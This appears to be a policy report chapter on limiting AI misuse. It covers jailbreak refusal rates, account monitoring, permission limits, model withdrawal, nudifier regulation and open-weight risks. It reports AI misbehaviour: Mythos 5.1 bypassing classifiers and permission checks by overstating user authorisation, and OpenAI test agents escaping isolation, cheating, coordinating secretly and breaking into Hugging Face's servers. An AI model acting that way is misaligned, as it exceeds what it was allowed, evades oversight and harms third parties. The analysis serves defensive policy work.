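OpenAI tries to reduce this problem by combining several layers. It reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and attributes the improvement to new training methods. Classifiers have to catch the requests that the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI also now considers more context when it monitors high-risk users, which should help when the purpose of a request is clear only from other conversations.

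### Watching accounts and closing them

Monitoring takes place after an exchange, so it cannot stop the first harmful answer. But it lets investigators compare thousands of exchanges and notice a purpose that is not apparent from any single request.

Anthropic reported such a case in November 2025. In mid-September its staff had noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The company concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool for espionage against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. The group had claimed to be doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic spent about ten days tracing the campaign and closed accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations and the authorities.

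The group nevertheless broke into a small number of its targets. Monitoring allowed Anthropic to end the campaign on its service and warn victims, but not in time to prevent the first intrusions. This account comes from Anthropic, which published few technical details that outsiders could check.

The group could easily claim to be security testers. Access levels address this weakness by requiring evidence before the work starts. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, its classifiers blocked simulated attacks for all general users, so a claim like the group's would not have been enough. The company said it would keep the block until it could better limit such work to people it knew to be legitimate.

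Monitoring can also improve earlier checks. OpenAI sets stricter limits for accounts it considers higher risk, so Astra refuses a wider range of their cybersecurity requests. Detecting a suspicious pattern one week can therefore help prevent a harmful answer the next. Closing an account is less effective if the same person can open a new one, which is another reason to verify identities.

These measures require records of how the system was used. Anthropic's verification programme requires customers to let the company keep their data so that it can look for misuse, with a temporary exception for some organisations whose agreements with Anthropic rule out storing data. Anthropic also plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control. Customers with secrets to protect have good reason to want these arrangements, but investigators could not reconstruct a campaign such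 as the one in 2025 without records of past conversations.

### Limiting what an application can do

Classifiers and monitoring mainly concern the people who use a model. If the AI system acts by itself, its operator must also limit what it can do, even when nobody intends harm. Chen and colleagues distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. Software between the two can block an action the model has chosen.

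The design of the connection affects how easily this software can judge an action. An agent that clicks on a screen can operate almost any program, but a click alone doesn't show its effect, and it may confirm the deletion of a year's records. A written command specifies the action, so the operator can usually record and check it more easily. But one command can also do far more damage than one click, so an operator that allows commands needs to restrict the files, accounts and networks they can reach.

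Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes two products that use such limits. In Red Team, agents look for flaws in a customer's applications from isolated environments, and an additional review controls which applications and network addresses they can reach. In Defense Factory, agents investigate flaws and write repairs, but engineers review and test each repair before adding it to the software. A mistake would start to affect other people only at that point, so the agents can experiment freely until then.

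Requiring approval for every small step would be less useful, because reviewers who face hundreds of requests a day are unlikely to read them all carefully. OpenAI monitors Astra more selectively, using classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop a task when they find signs of unauthorised behaviour. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming tool Codex, the user may then review the action and let the task continue. If another company's software is using the model through the API, the task simply stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

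An operator has to enforce these limits outside the model, because instructing the model to respect them may not be enough. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic interpreted these cases as attempts to finish the user's task. They made up fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored, or fewer than 100 per million.

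OpenAI tested how Astra responds to refusals. In simulated office tasks, an automatic reviewer rejected one of the model's actions, and the researchers checked whether Astra stopped, looked for a safer way, tried something similar or bypassed the reviewer. It never tried to bypass the reviewer. This is good evidence about the situations tested, but the Anthropic cases were found in daily work, where permission checks can be broken in ways that testers did not plan for.

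### Withdrawing a model

An operator that hosts its model can switch it off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such case. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, which led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for all users.

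Some US organisations received permission on 26 June to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Withdrawal was fast but imprecise because the operator lacked one piece of information about its users. It cut off honest users, including defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws, along with any attackers. It may also have hindered attackers very little. Anthropic reports that many less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though it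 says that government testers also considered its safeguards very strong.

The dispute was partly about how bad a jailbreak must be to justify such a step, and no common standard existed. Anthropic has since drafted one with several other companies. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
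- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker find it?

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one before. If the answer to the first question is "no further", the level is 0 regardless of the other answers. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

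This is a sensible way to avoid withdrawing a model over something anyone can already do. Its weakness is that the comparison includes other AI models, which become more capable with every release. A company could judge a jailbreak of its own model harmless because a competitor's model already gives the same help, and the competitor could use the same reasoning.

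## What can be done outside the AI system?

Withdrawing a model does not help people a criminal has already harmed, and it does not stop a criminal who moves to another company's model. Banks, email providers, police forces and courts can still limit the harm in both cases, often without any contact with the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such work adaptation. Adaptation reduces expected harm without changing which AI abilities exist or who has them. Filters, refusal training and access levels, by contrast, are "capability-modifying" measures, because they change what a model can do or who can use it.

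Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and adapting to the warming that happens anyway. The OECD estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

### From development to impact

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm as the end of a chain with five steps. Their running example is spear phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages tailored to specific people.

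1. Development: a company trains a model that can write convincing messages.
2. Diffusion: the model becomes available to users, including criminals.
3. Use: a criminal has it write emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer.
4. Initial harm: an employee believes one of them, and the criminal gets into the company's files.
5. Impact: the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die.

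Diffusion here means only that people get access, not the long-term spread through society that Janjeva and colleagues mean by the word.

Capability-modifying measures act before the first two steps, and adaptation acts before the other three. Adaptation can help people avoid the harmful use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy its effects.

| | Phishing at an arms manufacturer | Manipulation of an election | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
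|---|---|---|---|
| **Avoid** | Make staff names and contact details harder to find | Make interference a crime; require proof that a person is behind each social media account | Agree with other countries to prosecute attackers |
| **Defend** | Train staff; flag suspicious emails; let few people open sensitive files | Record where genuine photos and videos come from; label AI-made ones | Use AI to find and repair flaws; share warnings |
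| **Remedy** | Keep some false documents among the real ones | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, hold the election again | Give hospitals backup power; rehearse repairs |

Punishment is hard to classify because it follows one harm but can prevent others. Bernardi and colleagues count a fraudster's sentence as avoidance because its main effect is to deter further fraud. Some of the measures have been used before. For example, Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections. Bernardi and colleagues offer the examples as an aid to brainstorming and make no claim about how well any of them works.

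Their first argument for adaptation is that training powerful models is getting cheaper. The computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. The more developers there are, the less a government can rely on supervising all of them, and some will release models without safeguards. Adaptation also doesn't restrict legitimate uses. Better protection against outbreaks, for example, does not limit what scientists can learn from a model, whereas filtering does.

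Adaptation takes organisation. People have to identify a risk, find possible responses, put some of them into practice, measure the results and then start again. Pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom fell partly because of planned measures such as speed limits and safety campaigns. Measures that act on the model can also help people adapt, because tests before release show defenders what to expect and staged release gives them time to prepare.

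### Starting from the harm

Adaptation adds steps to the end of the usual chain. Some AI governance researchers want policymakers to start at that end and work backwards. They criticise current policy for concentrating on models, and they distinguish harm from hazards, which are things that could lead to harm. If each company reduces the hazards in its own part of a system, the total harm may hardly change, because much of it comes from how the parts interact.

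Hurricane Katrina is one of their examples. The levees that broke in 2005 were the obvious hazard, and the response included a $14.5 billion flood control system. But weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure also contributed to the deaths of nearly 1,400 people, and better levees don't fix those problems. Similarly, a chatbot can harm a distressed user over a very long conversation as its safety training gradually loses effect. A developer that tests single answers for forbidden content may never see this.

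These critics therefore call for a sociotechnical approach, which covers people and institutions as well as technology. Policymakers would map everything that contributes to a particular harm before deciding where to act. A company that deploys AI would assess the risks of its own use, not every risk the model might pose. US guidance to federal agencies already asks for assessments of specific uses.

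The approach also lets people who don't own a model help manage its risks. Regulation scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal identified independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to act as requirements for standard-setting. A model developer has technical expertise and can change the model, but it is not independent when a bad test result would delay its own product, and it does not represent the people who may get hurt. Governments would therefore require or pay companies to bring in outsiders with the qualities the companies lack, and would fund those outsiders, since most charities cannot do such work unpaid.

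Some scholars argue that only AI companies have the knowledge and money to manage these risks, so regulators have no realistic alternative to relying on them. This is a good reason to keep companies involved, but not to let them work alone. A more serious weakness of dividing responsibility among many actors is that each can blame another, so each needs a definite task.

### Sexual images made without consent

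AI-made sexual images of real people are a good test of this approach because many organisations contribute to the harm. "Nudifier" apps and sites turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic naked image or an explicit video. 444.hu's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) cites research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that found 181 such sites, with a combined average of more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. General systems can also make these images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January.

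**Training data.** In 2024 several AI developers promised the Biden administration that they would choose datasets responsibly, keep abusive images out of them and, for some models, remove nude images altogether. The organisation that compiles a dataset is better placed to do this than each developer, because cleaning it once benefits every model trained on it. It can compare the images with the databases of StopNCII and Take It Down, two services for victims that know the subject and have the trust of the people they help. Removing known abusive images protects the people in them, but a model trained on other nude images can still produce new abusive ones.

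When an image model produces a sexualised deepfake, the image itself is the harm, so the developer is right to filter it. The model cannot detect whether the person in a photograph consented, but the developer can refuse all requests for realistic naked pictures of named people with little loss to honest users, few of whom need them. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, gives OpenAI and Google as examples of companies that block these requests, and adds that users can get around the blocks.

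Operators of single-purpose apps and sites have the least reason to prevent the harm, since it is what they sell. *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps* (Bernard, 2025) describes research by Kaylee Williams of Columbia Journalism School. Of the apps, 26 offered a free trial or a free tier. Almost half had some procedure for taking images down, but this leaves the work to victims, who must first find out that the image exists.

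**Hosting and technical services.** These sites depend on ordinary companies. Krone's *KI-Deepfakes* (2026) reports that ten of the most visited sites all used Cloudflare, which helps websites run, and that eight let users log in with a Google account. One decision by such a supplier could affect many sites. GitHub, where programmers share software, promised in 2024 to prohibit tools designed to make such images.

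Apple and Google ban "nudify" apps but still host them in their app stores. *AI “Nudify” apps are still slipping through Google and Apple’s app stores* (Arora, 2026) and *Apple and Google face scrutiny over ‘nudify’ app links* (The News International) cover two reviews by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group. *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* (IBTimes Australia) covers an investigation by the European non-profit AI Forensics.

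| Review, 2026 | What the researchers found | What the stores did |
|---|---|---|
| January | 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on the App Store; 700 million downloads and $117 million in revenue | Apple removed 28 and later restored two; Google suspended several |
| April | 20 on Google Play and 18 on the App Store; 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue | Apple removed 15; Google suspended several |
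| September | A network of more than 400 apps and websites posing as pet-photo editors, language tutors and the like; 27 live on Google Play, with 350,000 downloads | Apple removed 19; Google had already removed most |

The reviews counted different apps, so the falling numbers do not prove that the stores improved. Both companies took a share of the revenue. The apps in the September network changed after passing review, which shows the limits of checking an app only once. At one point the network's operators registered about 30 new websites a week.

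**Advertising and search.** In June 2025 CBS News found hundreds of advertisements for nudifiers on Meta's platforms, and Meta announced new technology to detect them. The American Sunlight Project's *Meta's Unsuccessful Crackdown* then reported more than 4,000 further advertisements. EU law requires platforms to disclose who pays for an advertisement, but Meta's system accepted names such as "AB" or "111". Meta gave accurate business details for the same apps in Singapore and Taiwan, so it could apparently have done so in Europe. After the AI Forensics investigation, Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts. Search engines can act later in the chain. Microsoft promised a trial in which Bing would stop listing copies of images that victims had reported.

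At least five of the ten sites in Krone's report accepted Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut. Payment companies promised in 2024 to help cut off this business. They have leverage even over sites that offer free trials, because somebody has to pay for the trials. They have none over a person who runs a free model at home.

Since 2022, US federal law has let people sue whoever discloses their intimate images without consent. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish such images, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice. The act does not target the tools that generate the images, but San Francisco has moved to force Apple and Google to remove dozens of these tools, known as nudifiers.

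In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, criminal penalties are a form of avoidance and removal within 48 hours is a form of remedy. Few measures fall under defence, the step in between. Köver points out that almost any portrait on the internet can serve as the raw material, so people can do very little beforehand except keep their faces offline.

### The European ban

The European Union banned the tools themselves. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he had wanted to stop reprimanding platforms and that "we should tackle the technology behind it and ban it". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

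The ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the exception, which requires the person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, three kinds of conduct are illegal:

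- putting a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content
- putting a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it
- using a system for that purpose.

The second rule applies to general image generators and chatbots such as Grok. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) explains that the safeguards must reliably prevent such content, account for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse once it is discovered. Anyone can alter an open model, and the civil society group AlgorithmWatch had warned that making developers of these models liable for every misuse would stifle research and favour the largest companies. According to Köver, the new rules make a person who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, responsible for the result as if it were a new system.

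The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament approved the wider package of changes by 423 votes to 57. Support for the law was therefore broad, but there was little enforcement at first.

On the first morning of the ban, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Most appeared to rely on users ticking a box to confirm consent. In a test with a photorealistic picture of a person who does not exist, none of the ten sites refused the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six produced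 a naked image for free. Krone's account, which credits the German think tank Agora, matches except that it gives the last figure as five.

The test did not use a real person's photograph. This avoided harm, but it also means the test cannot quite prove a breach, because the law protects identifiable people. An operator could claim that its system would have refused a real photograph. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either to see how the sites process pictures or to have legal permission to test them with photographs that real people donate for the purpose.

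Enforcing rules also requires working regulators. National authorities do most of the enforcing of the EU's AI Act, together with the European Commission's AI Office. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* cites a Politico report that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no authority fifteen months after the deadline to appoint one, and that eleven countries had only temporary arrangements. Germany's Federal Network Agency, by contrast, has more than 40 new posts for its work under the Act.

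The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced that the Commission had used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reach users and what they have done about it. That adds pressure on distributors, who are easier to find than an anonymous operator abroad. Payment and hosting firms were not among the four, although the human rights group Witness wants oversight to include payment services. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban at least to make large companies think harder about safeguards, which is a more modest and more likely result than closing the sites.

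### How much of the defence belongs downstream?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, because whether an answer does harm depends on the context. For example, a polite email asking someone to open a document could be marketing or phishing, depending on the link and the sender, and the model that drafts it lacks this context. Email providers and web browsers have more of it, so Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences there. In 2025 they extended this into a general argument for resilience. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly, and this would give society time to adapt as it did to earlier technologies.

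The nudifier case partly supports them. No image model can observe whether the people in a photograph consented. At least two of the sites Mantzarlis examined sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to run. Alibaba cannot switch off other people's copies, so the remaining options are all outside the model.

Measures outside the AI system take effect slowly compared with misuse. A person who wants to humiliate a classmate needs only a photograph and a few minutes, while honest organisations may need decades to reorganise their work around AI. Grok produced its three million images in eleven days. The European Parliament had called for action against nudifiers in November 2025, before this happened, but the ban did not apply until more than a year later. X announced restrictions on Grok in January. Whatever their quality, the company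 could change its system within weeks, faster than any legislature acted.

A late response can't repair some harms. Bernardi and colleagues, who favour adaptation, concede that AI may create problems faster than institutions can deal with them, and that some damage could become permanent if left unchecked even briefly. They note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A delay that long would be unacceptable with an engineered disease. On a smaller scale, a platform can delete an intimate image within 48 hours, but that doesn't remove the copies people have already saved.

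There are also many downstream defenders, and some are less able to respond than others. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model makes it easy to exploit a flaw in software that 5,000 hospitals use, and 95% of them install the fix within a week. That would be an excellent result, but it would leave 250 hospitals open to attack, probably the ones with the fewest technical staff. A safeguard in the model would protect all 5,000 until attackers had another model of equal ability, which may take only months. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the safeguard cannot replace the fixes. It is useful mainly because it gives the slower hospitals time to install them.

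Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release for this reason, and want defenders to get the strongest AI tools first. Early access helps only defenders who are ready to use it. Many hospitals have nobody to install a fix on the day it appears, and hiring someone depends on health budgets, which AI developers don't control.

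## What changes when the model's weights are published?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers, so the developer can no longer refuse requests, close accounts or switch the model off. According to *Beyond Release* (2025), developers who keep their models closed say they do so because they cannot monitor a downloaded model and have less power to intervene or revoke access.

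A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses control over how they are used. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests powerful models for the British government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, warns that people can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users three days after releasing it. If it had published the weights on the first day, it could only have asked people to stop using them. A developer can publish a repaired version of an open model, but users don't have to install it.

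### Which measures survive

The table compares four kinds of access. In hosted fine-tuning, customers send training examples to the developer, which retrains a copy of the model for them and keeps that copy on its own servers.

| Mitigation | Internal use only | Hosted service | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Survives | Survives | Survives if the developer screens customers' examples | Survives until someone trains the knowledge back in |
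| Refusal training | Survives | Survives, though some users get round it | May weaken with each customer's training | Anyone can remove it |
| Testing | The developer can act on results at any time | The developer can act on results at any time | Each modified copy needs its own tests | Results can change only the decision to publish |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Survive | Survive | Survive | Only where a host chooses to run them |
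| Monitoring and closing accounts | Survive | Survive | Survive | Only on a host's own service |
| Limits on tools and permissions | Survive | Survive | Survive | Whoever runs the copy sets them |
| Withdrawal | Survives | Survives | Survives | Lost |
| Defences outside the AI system | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive |

Refusal training stays in the published weights, but a little fine-tuning can remove it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals without fine-tuning, by asking again a few times. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model's safeguards allowed it to help agents develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the US models CAISI used for comparison.

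Hosted fine-tuning is riskier than an ordinary hosted service. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* cites experiments in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards even though the users did not intend it. But the developer still holds every copy, so it can reject suspicious training examples, limit what customers may change, and delete a copy that fails a test.

The first three columns apply only if nobody steals the weights. A thief would have the same freedom as someone who downloads an open model, so a closed developer's downstream measures depend on its protection against theft.

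### Seven levels of access

In its 2023 study, the Institute for Security and Technology divided the range between closed and open into seven levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Nothing | Everything |
| 1. Paper publication | A technical description | Control the model, but not the ideas in the paper |
| 2. Query access through an API | The model's answers | Filter and limit requests, revoke access |
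| 3. Modular access through an API | Also some information about the model's components or training | Log use, prevent modification, revoke access |
| 4. Gated download | Model files, after an application or registration | Know who downloaded them and refuse further downloads |
| 5. Non-gated download | Model files, for anyone | Count downloads and withhold some components |
| 6. Fully open | Every component | Nothing that would undo the release |

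Developers lose the most control between levels 3 and 4, when copies of the model leave their servers. Restricting who may download the weights adds little control. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers whom it approved case by case, and the weights leaked online one week after it began taking requests. Meta later released LLaMA 2 under a licence that forbids using it to train other models, but a licence mainly deters people who worry about being sued.

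The Institute's working group judged the risk of malicious use to be low at levels 0 and 1, low to medium at level 2, and higher as access grows. Other risks do not rise so steadily. The group rated the risk of a race to the bottom as low for query access but medium for a published paper, because a paper can reveal more to competitors. These ratings are expert judgements. The levels also leave out hosted fine-tuning, since the developer prevents outsiders from modifying the model at level 3, and outsiders can already take a copy of it at level 4.

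### What is left for policy

Kangeter uses this gradient to argue that policy for open models should concentrate on the stages before release, because restrictions on use are less effective when nobody can enforce them centrally. He recommends responsible data collection, red teaming before release, and transparency about how developers build their models. He also admits that at some stages "there may be no viable strategies", and advises policymakers against adopting superficial measures there.

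His own list doesn't fully follow that advice. It has entries at all seven stages, each labeled with the kinds of malicious use it addresses, but the labels don't show which entries still work once the weights are published. Three of the 12 entries for the period after release are forms of automatic monitoring, which nobody can impose on a private copy. Prosecution and channels for reporting abuse still work because they act on people, not on the model.

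The upstream measures have limits too. Of Kangeter's three, only data collection changes what the model knows, while red teaming and transparency produce information. The experiments on data filtering showed that someone with the right documents can easily undo the protection it gives. If red teaming reveals a danger that further training cannot remove, the only effective response is not to publish the weights.

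The decision to publish is thus the developer's last point of control. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed this decision in August. The company warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Testing can reveal weaknesses while the company can still act on them. But other people can remove most of these safeguards once the weights are published, so the delay matters most if Z.ai was prepared to cancel publication.

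Governments may not be closely reviewing decisions to publish weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* said in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

After publication, other companies still have some control:

- **Hosting sites.** A site such as Hugging Face, where developers publish models, can take a dangerous one down. This makes the model harder to find but does not reach copies that people have already downloaded.
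- **Cloud providers.** The largest open models need so much hardware that most people rent it or pay someone else to run the model. These providers can check requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does.
- **App stores.** Kangeter suggests that stores restrict the kinds of application people may build on a foundation model. The nudifier apps that changed after passing review show how sellers get round such rules.

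Cloud providers probably have the most influence over the strongest open models. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) summarises a September 2026 report by Mozilla. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the configuration in the report uses at least 64 specialised chips. On an index of general ability, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

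However, a criminal needs only one careless provider, and the hardware barrier falls with time. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of the best models within a year. Controls at cloud providers may therefore delay misuse by people without a data centre for some months longer than a closed model's own safeguards do.

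### The risk that publication adds

Supporters of openness reply that losing control of a model matters only if it leads to more harm than would have happened anyway. Stanford HAI discusses an October 2023 study in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined what a malicious user could learn from open models about making a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The researchers recommended what amounted to a ban on open foundation models. Stanford HAI calls for a more precise analysis. Showing that a model gives dangerous information is not enough, because a search engine, a textbook or an older open model might give the same information.

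A better test would compare people who have the model and the internet with similar people who have only the internet. Suppose 30 of 100 people complete a dangerous task with the model and 28 of 100 complete it without. Publication then adds 2 successes per 100 people, though the 30 would look alarming without the comparison.

This way of counting can miss a large total increase when models keep improving. Each published model becomes part of what is already available, so the next one looks harmless by comparison. Ten releases that each add 2 people would add 20 in total, yet each would pass the test. To catch this, a regulator would have to compare each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous model.

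Lower prices are also part of the added risk. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model, although it didn't get as far in the attack.

The benefits of openness should be weighed against the risks. AISI says that organisations can run an open model without sending any data to its developer, adapt it to their work, and rely on a version that nobody can change or discontinue. A hospital group could keep patients' letters on its own computers and avoid unannounced updates that make earlier tests unreliable. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires the weights. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a US civil liberties group,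 joined Mozilla in urging the US Secretary of Commerce to protect openness in AI.

The two sides disagree most about defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web quotes its chief executive, Clem Delangue, as arguing that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

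An experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026 supports Papadatos on speed. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in their code before they deliver them to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. But the result also suggests that developers could defend against such attacks without controlling any model, by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

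### What a few months are worth

Open models usually follow closed ones of similar ability, and the delay determines how long a closed model's safeguards can matter. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The difference was 8 points on its index, which combines many tests. That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

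AISI measured the delay for hacking in two ways. First, it gave models 70 short tasks, some suited to beginners and some to experts, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. Second, AISI used a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of an expert's work. GLM-5.2 got as far in this network as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders of a real one. Through most of 2025, AISI had found a delay of six to ten months.

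Later estimates do not show the gap narrowing steadily. In September 2026 Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In October Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The newest estimate, from December, is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. These measurements use different tests, so they cannot form a single trend, but most lie between three and seven months.

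A delay measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. AISI reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded. AISI's comparison with GLM-5.2 cannot be used to predict when open models will match them. CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2 rates it as significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

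A simple calculation shows what a safeguard on a closed model gains. Suppose that a new ability would let criminals carry out 10 successful attacks a month, and that defenders repair the weaknesses at a steady rate until none remain after T months. Without safeguards, the total is 10 × T ÷ 2 attacks, or 60 if T is 12. Now suppose that safeguards stop all misuse of closed models for L months, until an equally capable open model appears and the criminals switch to it. The share of attacks that the safeguards prevent is

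1 − (1 − L/T)².

| Time defenders need for all repairs | Attacks prevented if open models are 4 months behind | Attacks prevented if they are 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 56% | 83% |
| 24 months | 31% | 50% |
| 60 months | 13% | 22% |

The safeguards are worth more when defenders work quickly. If defenders made no repairs, the safeguards would only postpone the attacks by L months. The figures are optimistic because they assume that every closed model has perfect safeguards and that defenders start work on the first day. Defenders can start that early only if they get access before the public does.

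The calculation fits some harms better than others. Software companies can repair many flaws within months, so a delay of four to seven months can prevent much of the damage. Protection against a new disease may take years to build, which would put the harm from disease nearer the bottom row. AISI warns that its results for hacking are not evidence of the delay in other fields.

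## What if the harm happens before release?

Many safety rules assume that a model puts no outsider at risk while only its developer has access to it, because the developer keeps every means of controlling it. In its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets rules for dangerous abilities, OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High level. It promises them during development as well only if a model reaches the higher, Critical level, whatever its plans for release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has deployed externally, and internal ones only "in some cases".

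OpenAI first rated a model Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026. By then, its agents had broken into another company's servers during a test, and most of those agents were running a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Harm during testing

The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July during tests of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), copies of an internal research model worked as agents on isolated virtual computers, each on its own task. They escaped isolation, exchanged messages on an improvised message board and searched the internet for answers to the test. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took login credentials and some private data. They also took control of part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's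 own research clusters. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

None of this improved the agents' scores. Most of them had already got the correct answer by cheating and continued anyway. The tasks were part of the problem, because the test included 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

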